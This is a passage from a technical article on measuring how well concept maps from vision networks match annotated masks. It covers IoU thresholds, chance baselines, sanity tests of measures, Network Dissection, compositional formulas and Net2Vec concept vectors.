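Sigmoid values are often uncalibrated, so a cut-off of 0.5 can be better or worse than this calculation suggests. Net2Vec, for example, weights its training loss to move the best cut-off towards 0.5. A fixed 0.5 is reasonable for a concept vector trained this way, and nobody can tune it to inflate the score. It is risky for vectors obtained in other ways, such as by averaging other vectors, because nothing has set the scale of their output.

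A quantile threshold doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, because it marks a fixed share of all values. Network Dissection, for example, marks the top 0.5% of each channel. But the share also fixes the size of the predicted area in advance. If the concept covers 4% of all pixels and the threshold marks 1%, the pooled IoU can't exceed 0.25, even when every marked pixel is correct.

One can also tune the cut-off on held-out labelled images. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* argues that fixed cut-offs mislead comparisons. The best value depends heavily on the data and the network, so a fixed one may favour some methods over others. Earlier papers in that field used 0.2 or 0.15, and one chose its value by "observing a few qualitative results". The paper proposes separate splits for tuning and testing. For 100 OpenImages classes, for example, it uses 25 labelled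 images per class for tuning and 50 for testing.

That is a small number of images, so a choice made on them might not carry over to the test images. For each of six localisation methods, the researchers ranked the hyperparameter settings on the tuning images and again on the test images. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was at least 0.87 for every method and network, where 1 means identical rankings and around 0 means unrelated ones. A cut-off is a single number, so it should be easier to tune than the settings in that experiment. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) uses the same kind of split to choose a percentile for rescaling its maps.

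Some papers report the highest IoU over all cut-offs. *Background-aware Classification Activation Map for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) reports this peak IoU alongside average precision. If the same cut-off applies to the whole test set, the peak is only slightly inflated. Choosing the best cut-off for each image separately inflates the score more, because the ground truth then helps set the size of every predicted mask.

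Average precision removes the need to choose a threshold, and it suits comparisons between layers or methods. However, it doesn't describe any mask that a user would see, and pooling pixels from many images requires values that mean the same thing in all of them. Rescaling each concept map to run from 0 to 1 would be a mistake, because it gives every image a pixel with the value 1, even images in which the concept is absent. Researchers often rescale maps this way in object localisation, where they know that the object is in the picture.

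### What a map can score without the network

Whether an IoU of 0.4 is good depends on what a mask that ignores the image would score. The simplest such mask marks every pixel. Its IoU equals the concept's share of the image, because the intersection is the whole concept and the union is the whole image. If images A and B are 100×100 pixels, marking everything scores 0.40 on A and 0.01 on B. The real map's IoU is about twice as high on A and 25 times as high on B, so its low score on B is, in a way, more impressive.

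Net2Vec's average pooled IoU for parts of objects was below 0.05. *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* confirms the figure and notes that the baseline of constantly predicting all-white masks can reach it. The scores rose considerably with a different optimiser, loss, batch size and learning rate, so the low figure was mainly due to poor training and is weak evidence about the networks.

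On photographs of single objects, a fixed blob in the centre is a much harder baseline to beat. Suppose the object fills a 60×60 square in a 100×100 image and sits 10 pixels off centre both horizontally and vertically. Marking everything scores 0.36. A 60×60 square fixed at the centre of every image scores 0.53, or 0.72 if the object is only 5 pixels off centre in each direction. The high scores for close-up animal pictures in the previous section are therefore somewhat suspect, although this arithmetic alone doesn't show that the networks did no better than a blob.

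A good way to build the blob is to average the ground-truth masks of the training images and threshold the average at the level that gives the best IoU on those images. This also works for concepts that aren't central, giving "road" a band along the bottom and "sky" one along the top. For average precision, the averaged masks can serve as the map without thresholding. A constant map has an average precision equal to the concept's share of all pixels.

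### Tests of the measures themselves

A unit's score should fall when the labels are corrupted. Oikarinen and colleagues based two tests on this idea, using units (neurons, channels or linear combinations) that were each paired with a concept that fits them. In the *missing labels* test, they removed each positive label with probability one half. In the *extra labels* test, they added positive labels at random until there were about twice as many. For each of 18 measures, they recorded the share of units whose score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in eight settings with image and language models.

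Segmentation uses the unit's activity to predict the labels. Oikarinen and colleagues do the reverse, which swaps the names of precision and recall and changes which curve "average precision" refers to. The table uses the segmentation names.

| Measure | Score fell with half the labels missing | Score fell with labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Dice | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
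| Average precision | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Pixel accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

(Correlation is Pearson's, between the unit's raw values and the labels. The ROC area is the chance that a random positive has a higher value than a random negative.)

Extra labels don't lower precision, since they never turn a correct detection into a wrong one. In the paper's example, a unit responds to the three pets among six animal photographs. The label "animal" gets a precision of 1, as does the correct label "pet", but its IoU is only 0.5. Recall has the opposite weakness, in that extra detections don't lower it. The label "dog" gets a recall of 1 because the unit responds to every dog, but its IoU is 0.67.

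Accuracy is a poor measure here because most concepts are rare, so correct negatives make up most of the score. If a unit matches its concept perfectly, removing half of the concept's positive labels lowers the IoU by 0.5, however rare the concept is. It lowers accuracy by only half the concept's frequency, which is 0.005 for a concept that covers 1% of the data.

Average precision, in the form used for segmentation, is a borderline case. It passed on real units, but in a simulation it failed to detect the doubled labels for a concept present in half the data. Doubling those labels makes almost everything positive, so any map gets a precision near 1. Average precision is therefore not very informative for concepts such as "sky" or "road" when they fill nearly the whole frame.

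IoU passed the test on average, but for the output units of one scene classifier, it fell for only 57% of units when half the labels were removed. IoU can fail the test when the predicted map is far smaller than the concept, because removing labels then barely changes the score. For example, a map that marks 100 of a concept's 10,000 pixels and nothing else has an IoU of 0.0100. If half the concept's pixels lose their labels, including 50 of the marked ones, the IoU becomes 50/5,050, or 0.0099. Very low IoUs are therefore poor evidence about which of two labels fits better.

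These experiments used labels for whole images and for words, but the arithmetic depends only on the counts, so it also applies to pixel masks. Real annotation errors in masks come in patches, such as an unlabelled wheel, rather than as scattered pixels. This is probably not a serious problem, since Oikarinen and colleagues got much the same results when they replaced the random labels with real narrower and broader categories.

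They also checked whether each measure ranks the correct concept above wrong ones, mostly for output units, whose meaning is known. Correlation did best with 0.88 out of 1, against 0.81 for IoU and 0.69 for average precision in the segmentation form. They suggest that reducing the values to on or off loses information. Cosine similarity came close to correlation, but adding a constant to all activations ruined its performance. Correlation between a concept map's values and the mask looks like an underused alternative, although it may not measure outlines as well as it identifies the concepts of output units.

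Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, degraded the network's features instead of the labels. They studied sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a list of features, most of which are zero for any given image. They used F1 to find the features that best matched each annotated attribute, separately for trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations. The F1 score was clearly lower without training. A popular measure of whether a feature responds to similar images hardly changed, and a measure of whether similar images stay close together was higher for the untrained autoencoder.

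The untrained score was above zero and grew with the number of features, because more candidates mean more matches by chance. Klotz and colleagues subtract it. Chance matches also raise the reported IoU when someone picks the best of 256 or 2,048 channels for a concept.

In their other experiment, they edited photographs so that a single attribute changed or one kind of object vanished, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off. For one type of autoencoder on bird photographs, the F1 match kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On edited COCO images, a higher F1 match did not go with a better response. A feature can therefore get a high F1 because of coincidences in the data, even though F1 passes the sanity checks. IoU has no obvious protection against this either.

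### Detection Accuracy

Two maps with the same mean IoU can make very different errors. Suppose ten images contain the concept. One map overlaps the concept in every image, but so coarsely that each IoU is 0.10. The other matches it exactly in one image and doesn't overlap it at all in the other nine. Both have a mean IoU of 0.10.

Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, proposed a measure that separates them:

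Detection Accuracy = (images in which the predicted mask touches the concept) / (images that contain the concept)

The coarse map scores 1 and the erratic one 0.1. One shared pixel is enough to count as a match, so the score doesn't depend on the quality of the outline and a coarse grid has little effect on it. This makes the measure useful for small concepts in deep layers, where low resolution limits how high the IoU can be.

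Makinwa and colleagues designed Detection Accuracy for a different problem, judging compositional explanations. When a channel's formula is chosen by IoU, longer formulas almost automatically score higher. In a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, a formula of three concepts scored higher than a single concept on IoU for 99.8% of channels, but on Detection Accuracy for only 43%. As the formulas grew to ten concepts, average IoU rose and average Detection Accuracy fell.

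They also asked which measure better reflects how well the network classifies. For each channel, they computed the network's accuracy on the images where the channel fired and its concept was present. With single-concept labels, this accuracy correlated at 0.58 with Detection Accuracy but only 0.04 with IoU. A correlation across channels doesn't show that a channel contributes to the classification.

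Detection Accuracy is a bad target for optimisation. When Makinwa and colleagues used it to select the formulas, about 86% of channels ended up with a single concept, and the correlation with the network's accuracy dropped from 0.49 to 0.36. The problem is worse for concept maps, because a map that marks every pixel gets a perfect score. The score also ignores images without the concept, so in the three-image example it is 2 out of 2 whatever the map marks in image C. One should therefore also report the share of concept-free images in which the map marks anything, which here is 1 out of 1.

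### When to add a boundary measure

For large objects, IoU is not very sensitive to errors in the outline. If the concept is a 200×200 square and the prediction overshoots it by 4 pixels on every side, the IoU is still 0.92. A boundary measure compares only the edges. One common version takes a band of fixed width just inside each mask's outline and computes the IoU of the two bands. With 4-pixel bands, the bands don't overlap and the score is 0. With 8-pixel bands, the score is 0.33, so the band width has to be reported with the score.

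Most concept maps don't need a boundary measure. If a grid position stands for 32 image pixels, an error of 4 pixels at the edge reflects the interpolation more than the network. The measure also adds nothing for small objects, because the band fills the whole object and the score is the same as ordinary IoU. It is worth using when the concept is large, the layer's grid is fine enough to follow the concept's edge, and the edge matters for the application, as a tumour's margin does. The band should be wider than the disagreement between two careful annotators.

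### Splits and uncertainty

Fitting a vector, choosing its settings and reporting its score require three separate sets of images. People tend to forget that the settings include the layer and the cut-off. The protocol in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* reserves the test images for the final report. Repeatedly evaluating different configurations on them violates the protocol, because each evaluation leaks some information from the labels. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so all frames of a recording belong in the same set.

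Even with clean splits, the score depends on which photographs are in the test set. This variation should be estimated across images rather than pixels, since thousands of pixels from one car are closer to one observation than to thousands. For mean per-image IoU, the standard error is the standard deviation across images divided by the square root of the number of images. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a hundred images give a 95% interval of about ±0.05, and 25 images give about ±0.10. Many differences between layers or methods in this literature are smaller than that.

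Pooled IoU has no such simple formula, but the bootstrap can estimate its interval. It draws as many images as the test set contains, with replacement, computes their pooled IoU, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. With only A and B, there are four equally likely draws, with pooled IoUs of 0.75, 0.72, 0.72 and 0.25. The 0.25 comes from drawing B twice, which shows how much the pooled score of 0.72 depends on A.

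If two maps are scored on the same images, the differences on each image can reveal a gap too small to detect from the separate intervals. Suppose two layers have mean IoUs of 0.60 and 0.57 on the same hundred images, each with an interval of ±0.05. The intervals overlap widely, but if the difference on each image has a standard deviation of 0.08, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.008, and the gap of 0.03 is clearly more than noise.

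*Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* fits concept vectors with five-fold cross-validation and reports very low variance. This means the fit is stable when some of the training images change, but it doesn't measure how the score would vary with other test images.

If the claim is about a network in general rather than only the concepts tested, the concepts are a sample too. With twenty concepts and a standard deviation of 0.2 between them, the standard error is about 0.045, and adding more images of the same concepts won't reduce it. Resampling the concepts first, and then the images within each, accounts for variation in both.

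## Reading a concept from a single channel

The simplest concept map uses a single channel, so there are no weights to train. In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues make such a map from every channel in a layer and look for the Broden concept each map matches best.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and store the channel's activations.
2. Find the threshold that 0.5% of these values exceed, counting every grid position in every image. Each channel gets its own threshold, which is the same for all images.
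3. Enlarge the channel's grid to the size of the mask by bilinear interpolation, with each value placed at the centre of its receptive field.
4. Mark the image pixels that reach the threshold, and compute the pooled IoU with each of the 1,197 concepts on the images that have labels from its category.
5. Label the channel with the concept that has the highest IoU, provided that the IoU exceeds 0.04.

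For the 256 channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, this means more than 306,000 scores, but the network has to process each image only once.

On a 7×7 grid, the 0.5% threshold keeps only about one position in every four images, so the mask is empty in at least three quarters of the images. A Network Dissection label therefore describes what makes a channel fire unusually strongly and leaves out most of its activity.

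### What the counts show

To summarise a layer, Bau and colleagues count its *unique detectors*, the different concepts that at least one channel detects. Two channels that both detect "airplane" count once. In the last convolutional layer, Zhou and colleagues found the most unique detectors in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained to recognise places had more than networks trained on ImageNet, probably because a scene consists of many objects.

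Some training choices changed the number of detectors without changing accuracy much. Batch normalisation, which rescales the activations during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels produced many more detectors at about the same accuracy, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added few new concepts. The training task also affects which concepts appear. A network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour as input.

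A high IoU doesn't guarantee that a person would choose the same label. Zhou and colleagues showed raters the image patches that most activated a channel and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They used only channels that people had been able to describe (the earlier counts of colour and object channels by layer have the same restriction). In AlexNet's first layer, raters accepted 37% of the labels from Network Dissection and 82% of those written by people. In the fifth layer, they accepted 71% and 91%. People had described 194 of the fifth layer's 256 channels, so slightly more than half of all 256 had an automatic label that raters accepted. Raters accepted 75% of the automatic object labels in this layer, but only 39% of the texture labels.

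### Does it matter that it is a channel?

A layer with 256 channels has infinitely many other directions, each a weighted sum of the channels. If most of them matched a concept as well as single channels do, there would be no reason to study single channels. Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces each channel with a mixture of all 256.

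If one channel detects cars and another detects trees, rotating the two by 45 degrees produces one channel that is their sum and another that is their difference. The sum channel fires on both cars and trees, so it is a poor detector of either. The rotation loses no information, because later layers could reverse it exactly.

A full random rotation of the activations reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet, and the number fell in both. When they retrained the later layers of an AlexNet, accuracy was 51.7% on rotated activations and 51.9% on unrotated ones, so the network performed about as well with far fewer interpretable channels.

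The rotated directions also show why one shouldn't judge a detector by its top images alone. One mixture seemed to detect heads consistently in the images that activated it most, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single channel.

The experiment shows that channels are better than random directions, but not that they are the best directions. A mixture trained for a particular concept usually beats the best single channel.

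*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for the rotation result. AlexNet applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, to each channel. Suppose two channels have the values 1 and −1. Adding them before ReLU gives 0, while adding them after ReLU gives 1. In general, mixing channels before ReLU isn't equivalent to any mixing after it. Godfrey and colleagues prove that the only exceptions, among reversible linear changes, are reordering the channels and multiplying them by positive numbers. Both keep the channels separate, so ReLU gives individual channels a special role, whereas a layer without such a function has no special directions.

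If this explanation is right, rotation shouldn't reduce the share of interpretable channels where there is no ReLU. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, which adds the output of each block of layers to the block's input and then applies ReLU. The share fell with rotation, as in AlexNet, but it didn't fall in a ResNet-50 trained without that final ReLU. In ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also has no ReLU at the end of its blocks, the share rose. The two networks without the final ReLU had far fewer interpretable channels before rotation, which left less room for a fall, but that can't explain the rise in ConvNeXt.

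The result comes from only three networks, but the theory predicted the difference, so it deserves some weight. It is worth checking whether a layer ends in ReLU before labelling its single channels. The blocks of a standard vision transformer also end in a plain addition, so single channels are probably a poor choice there too.

Even with ReLU, individual channels don't fully capture how a network organises its information. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one small network to the late layers of another, trained from a different random start. The joined network was nearly as accurate as the originals when the connection could mix channels freely, but at most layers accuracy dropped by up to about 10 percentage points when the connection could only reorder and rescale them. If both networks had learned the same features and stored each in its own channel, reordering and rescaling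 would have been enough.

### Why the scores are low

In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on places, the best single concept for each channel has an average IoU of only 0.059. Part of the reason is the 0.5% threshold, because a fixed share of marked pixels limits the IoU, as noted earlier. Let q be the share of pixels that the channel marks and p the share that shows the concept, both measured on the images that count towards the score. The intersection can't be larger than the smaller region, and the union can't be smaller than the larger one. Therefore

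IoU ≤ min(p, q) / max(p, q).

If the channel marks 0.5% of the pixels and the concept covers 5%, the bound is 0.10. The second column below gives the bound for other concept sizes, and the last column gives the share of marked pixels that must lie on the concept for the channel to reach 0.04.

| Pixels that show the concept | Highest possible IoU | Marked pixels that must be on the concept |
|---|---|---|
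| 0.1% | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 12% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.025 | cannot reach 0.04 |

The method is biased against large concepts. Broden gives every pixel one of eleven colours, so each colour covers about 9% of the pixels on average. A channel can be labelled with such a colour only if at least roughly three quarters of the pixels it marks are that colour. This may be one reason the labels in early layers, where colours are common, did so badly with the raters.

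The choice of images can change the bound on IoU considerably. Suppose the probe set is 1,000 street photographs of 10,000 pixels each, and cars cover 5% of the pixels, or 500,000. The channel marks 0.5% of all pixels, or 50,000, so the bound is 0.10. If we add 9,000 photographs of the same size without cars, the threshold drops until the channel marks 500,000 pixels, still 0.5% of the total. These could all fall on the cars, so the bound rises to 1, even though the network and the street photographs are the same.

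Only a channel that concentrates its firing on the street photographs gets that increase. A channel that fires equally often in all 10,000 still marks 0.5% of the street pixels. If the other photographs don't count towards the score, such as when they have no object labels, the bound stays at 0.10. If they do count, the bound is higher, but the false alarms lower the actual score. Network Dissection scores for the same channel therefore aren't comparable between probe sets, even if the concept looks the same in both.

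### Is 0.04 a reasonable cut-off?

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* criticises Network Dissection for setting a surprisingly low cut-off without explaining it. It adds that even the best examples have an IoU of only about 30%, and takes this to mean that the channel and the concept match "only to 30%".

The bound weakens the second criticism. For a concept that covers 1% of the pixels, IoU cannot exceed 0.50. If a channel scores 0.30, about 69% of the pixels it marks belong to the concept, and it covers about 35% of the concept. The channel is fairly precise but misses much of each object, partly because the threshold allows it to mark no more than half of the concept's pixels. Zhou and colleagues report scores above 0.25 for the best bus and airplane channels in ResNet and DenseNet, so these channels are better detectors than their scores suggest.

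The criticism of 0.04 is stronger. How strict the same cut-off is depends on the concept, as the last column of the table shows. A channel can count as a detector of a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels even when 92% of the pixels it marks lie outside it. That is still about 15 times as many hits as random marking would give, but most people would hardly call it a detector. And because each channel is assigned the best-scoring of 1,197 concepts, some scores above 0.04 will be coincidences. In the rotation test, random directions produced about a fifth as many unique detectors as the real channels, which gives a rough idea of how many.

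Bau and colleagues write that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the networks in the same order. This defends their comparisons between networks, which all use the same concepts and the same threshold, but not a statement such as "this layer has 100 detectors" or the label of any one channel. The order also depends on what one counts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the number of unique detectors might favour large networks, and VGG comes first if one divides that number by the number of channels.

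Their statement about the cut-off doesn't apply to the 0.5% threshold either. Zhou and colleagues varied the share of marked positions from 0.25% to 4%. Fewer object labels appeared at smaller shares, and more channels got general labels such as colours and textures at larger ones. One channel responded most strongly to paintings and another to horses, but at a loose threshold both were labelled "brown". Zhou and colleagues conclude that a strict threshold reveals the more specific concept. That is reasonable, but some of this shift also follows from the bound, since a mask that covers 4% of the pixels best fits concepts of about that size. It would be sensible to report a channel's label at two or three thresholds and to give, alongside the IoU, the share of marked pixels that lie on the concept.

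### Combining concepts into a formula

A channel can also score badly because no single word describes what it detects. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) therefore proposed describing channels with logical formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

There are billions of ways to combine three of the 1,105 concepts into a formula, so Mu and Andreas use *beam search*, which keeps only the most promising candidates.

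1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every concept in turn, using AND, OR and NOT.
3. Score the new formulas, keep the ten best, and repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length.

Beam search is slow, and it can miss a good formula whose parts score badly on their own. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) found that a search for formulas of three concepts scored about 40,000 formulas and took more than an hour per channel on average. They reduced this to 129 formulas and less than two minutes by first calculating an optimistic estimate of each formula's IoU from the size and position of the masks. The search can safely skip any formula whose optimistic estimate is too low. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) includes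 a search of the same kind that goes through the candidates in order of estimated IoU and stops once the estimates fall below the lowest score in the beam.

In the ResNet-18 that Mu and Andreas studied, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. One channel had the label "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. Its three-concept formula reached 0.12, and its ten-concept formula, which includes pitches, courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, reached 0.17. The channel evidently detects sports fields in general, for which Broden has no single label.

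Mu and Andreas then inspected the ten-concept formulas of 128 channels. They judged that 69% of the channels had learned a meaningful combination and 31% fired for at least some unrelated concepts. Of the 88 meaningful channels, 50 had formulas with related words, such as different kinds of tower. Another 28 combined things that seem unrelated but look alike. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a detector of vertical rails. The remaining 10 detected a narrower version of a concept, such as water that isn't blue. People made these judgements by reading lists of up to ten words, and a person may find a theme in such a list even when there is none.

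Some formulas led to correct predictions about the network. The channel for non-blue water contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas made the water in a photograph blue, the network classified it as "grotto" instead, and so did other networks. This result is better evidence for the formula than its IoU, although the researchers picked the examples by hand.

### When longer formulas fit by chance

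Longer formulas almost automatically get a higher IoU, as noted earlier, so the question is how much of the gain is real.

Suppose the current formula has an IoU of 0.05, and OR adds a concept that doesn't overlap with it. By the same reasoning as for the choice of a cut-off, the IoU rises if the channel fires on more than 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%, of the new concept's pixels. The channel fires on 0.5% of all pixels, so this is about ten times its average rate. A concept that appears in only a few images can reach that rate by coincidence, because firing comes in patches and one patch in the right place is enough. With more than a thousand concepts to try at every step, the search is likely to find some that do.

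Mu and Andreas found that only 42% of single-concept labels belonged to just one channel, compared with 97% of three-concept formulas and all ten-concept formulas. They see this as a sign that the channels are specialised. It could also be due to overfitting, since formulas with a few accidental terms would nearly always be unique too.

A simple test is to search for the formula on half of the images and score it on the other half, where terms that fitted by chance should no longer raise the score. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how high the IoU gets when there are no learned concepts to find. Another option is to stop adding concepts once Detection Accuracy no longer improves. When Makinwa and colleagues did this, 245 of the 512 channels in a ResNet-18 kept a single concept. On inspection, 179 of these concepts were good summaries of the longer formulas they replaced.

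### Looking below the strongest activations

Since the 0.5% threshold excludes most of a channel's activity, La Rosa and colleagues extended the search to all non-zero activations. They used k-means clustering, which groups similar values, to divide each channel's activations into five ranges. They then searched each range separately for the best formula of three concepts. The table shows the results for the last layer of a ResNet-18. The last column gives the share of channels whose formula for that range was what they call *unspecialised*.

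| Range | Average IoU | Unspecialised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The lowest range has the best IoU but the least informative formulas. Most are lists of colours, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and the same few recur across many channels. La Rosa and colleagues found that untrained networks produce such formulas in every range, so they treat them as default labels that the search converges to when the activations are random.

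The high IoU comes from the size of the regions. Two unrelated masks that each cover 0.5% of the pixels have an expected IoU of about 0.0025, but if each covers 40%, it is 0.25. A score of 0.27 in the lowest range can therefore be due to chance, while 0.09 in the highest range can be a real match. The method averages 0.15 over the five ranges, compared with 0.08 for ordinary compositional explanations, but this advantage comes largely from the two lowest ranges.

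The unspecialised range seems to be the one closest to zero rather than the lowest. In a DenseNet layer without ReLU, where activations can be negative, the middle range had default labels in 95% of the channels and the lowest range in only 5%. Strongly negative values can therefore also carry information about a concept. Network Dissection misses this information because it uses only the highest activations.

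In the ReLU network, the formulas often became more specific from lower to higher ranges. For example, one channel detected streets in increasingly specific settings. Lower ranges also tended to cover the area around whatever the highest range marked. Some of this effect probably comes from the interpolation, since enlarging a coarse grid puts a ring of intermediate values around every peak.

Other channels detected unrelated things at different activation strengths, such as windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 channels and found that about 85% had unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range. Mu and Andreas, who looked only at the strongest activations, had found 31%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a channel is more likely to be counted as unrelated when five formulas have to be related instead of one, and La Rosa and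 colleagues note that the judgement is subjective. Still, a label based on the top 0.5% of activations is a poor guide to what a moderate activation of the same channel means.

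## Training one concept vector for a whole dataset

In Net2Vec, Fong and Vedaldi learn one weight per channel for each concept, using all the annotated training images together, instead of searching for the best channel. These weights form a global vector.

### How Net2Vec works

For an image x and a list of weights w, the predicted map is

M(x; w) = σ( Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] )

- Aₖ(x) is the grid of channel k, after ReLU.
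- Tₖ is the channel's threshold, which 0.5% of its activations exceed, as in Network Dissection.
- 1[…] is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere.
- wₖ is the weight of channel k.
- σ is the sigmoid function, and the cut-off for the mask is again 0.5.

Each channel counts only as on or off, regardless of how far it exceeds its threshold. Because the formula has no constant term, no choice of weights can mark a position where no channel fires. In a layer with 256 channels, an average of about 1.3 channels (256 × 0.005) fire at each position. If they fired independently, 28% of the positions would have none. Real channels tend to fire in the same places, so the share is probably higher.

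The weighted sum is a 1×1 convolution, so it uses the same weights at every grid position. Each activation pixel is therefore one training example, with one feature per channel of the layer, so the fit is very close to logistic regression on activation pixels, except for the loss.

Let m be the map's value at a pixel, and let y be 1 if the pixel belongs to the concept and 0 if it doesn't. Up to a constant factor, training minimises the average over all pixels of

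−[ α · m · y + (1 − α) · (1 − m) · (1 − y) ]

Here 1 − α is the concept's average share of the image. For a concept that covers 1% of the pixels, a concept pixel has a weight of 0.99 and a background pixel has a weight of 0.01, so the two classes have the same total weight.

Fong and Vedaldi train and score each vector only on images that contain its concept. They therefore never train or score a "horse" vector on an image of a field with cows and no horses, so its score doesn't measure whether it would mark the cows.

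### One channel against all of them

Fong and Vedaldi tested the method on the 682 Broden concepts with pixel masks, mainly in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They compared the learned combination of channels for each concept with the best single channel, which they picked on the training images, and scored both on validation images. The combination had a higher pooled IoU on average, and for some colours its IoU was up to four times as high.

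The combination matched or beat the single channel for 91.6% of concepts in the first convolutional layer, but for only 75.7% in the fifth. The single channel did better for the other concepts in the fifth layer, about 166 of them. Training could always have found a combination almost as good as the single channel, because putting all the weight on one channel is a possible choice of weights. Fong and Vedaldi traced the failures to two kinds of concept. Some had few training images, mostly between 10 and 100, and the weights overfitted. Others covered less than 1% of the image on average, which made training unstable.

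The advantage was larger in networks trained without human labels, for example by tracking objects in video. In these networks, the combination scored 5 to 6 times as high as the single channel, compared with 2 to 4 times in networks trained on labels. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that networks trained without labels spread concepts over more channels. The higher ratios are only weak evidence for this, because a very low single-channel score also raises the ratio.

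The averages don't show that the best single channel had an IoU of 0 on many images of dogs and trains, often because no activation passed the threshold. To show typical results instead of the best ones, which is good practice when illustrating concept maps, Fong and Vedaldi sorted the images with a non-zero IoU by score and displayed one from each tenth. For "dog" and "airplane", the combined masks were informative for most of these images, even in the lowest tenth, while the single-channel masks were recognisable only in higher tenths.

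### How many channels a concept needs

To find out how many channels matter, Fong and Vedaldi trained a vector on all 256 channels of the fifth layer, kept those with the largest weights (positive or negative), and trained new weights for those channels alone. The segmentation score peaked at 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For materials and parts, the score fell when they used more.

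A fall in the score as channels are added is suspicious, because a larger set of channels can always reproduce the result of a smaller one by setting the extra weights to 0. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the fall to unstable training. The peaks therefore depend on the optimiser as well as the network, and a better fit might well use more channels. The number of channels at each peak is an upper limit on how many are needed to reach that score in the experiment, but it is not evidence that the other channels contain no information about the concept.

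The peak for objects led to a sparse variant with 16 non-zero weights, which Mikriukov and colleagues use as a baseline under the name Net2Vec-16. It is easier to inspect than a full vector, since a person can look at 16 channels one by one. But the number 16 comes from one AlexNet layer and may not suit layers with 1,000 or 2,000 channels. Retraining the 16 weights after choosing the channels, as Fong and Vedaldi did, is also important, because deleting the other weights can remove the negative ones that kept false alarms down.

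Some channels are also the best choice for several concepts. This is unavoidable with 682 concepts and 256 channels, but the sharing is very uneven. About 15% of the first layer's channels were the best choice for at least 20 concepts each, while many channels in the deeper layers were never the best choice for any. One channel in the fifth layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

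A channel's own score is still a rough guide to its weight. In the third to fifth layers, scores and weights correlated significantly for about 80% of concepts when negative weights were counted as 0. But with 256 channels, even a weak correlation of about 0.16 is significant at the 1% level used here.

### What comparing the vectors revealed

Fong and Vedaldi compared the concept vectors in a layer by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. They trained a second set of vectors to predict only whether an image contains the concept, from each channel's average activation over the image.

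| Concept | Nearest segmentation vectors | Nearest classification vectors |
|---|---|---|
| dog | cat 0.81, horse 0.73, muzzle 0.73 | muzzle 0.73, paw 0.65, tail 0.52 |
| house | building 0.77, henhouse 0.62, balcony 0.56 | path 0.56, dacha 0.54, hovel 0.54 |
| wheel | bicycle 0.86, motorbike 0.66, carriage 0.54 | headlight 0.66, car 0.53, bicycle 0.52 |

Fong and Vedaldi conclude that segmentation groups objects of the same category, while classification groups an object with its parts. This fits the tendency of classifiers to rely on things that often appear with a concept. But the contrast is far from clear-cut, since three of the five nearest neighbours of "dog" in segmentation are parts, including "ear" in fourth place and "tail" in fifth. Overlapping masks explain some of this, because the pixels of a dog's muzzle are also pixels of the dog.

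Adding and subtracting concept vectors gave results like those known from word vectors. "Grass" plus "blue" minus "green" came closest to "sky", and "tree" minus "wood" came closest to "plant", though the cosine similarities were only 0.17 for "sky" and 0.36 for "plant". Cosines between random directions in 256 dimensions scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the highest of 682 would typically be about 0.2. The similarity for "plant" is well above that, but the one for "sky" isn't. The only evidence for the "sky" result is that the word makes sense, and the researchers selected the example.

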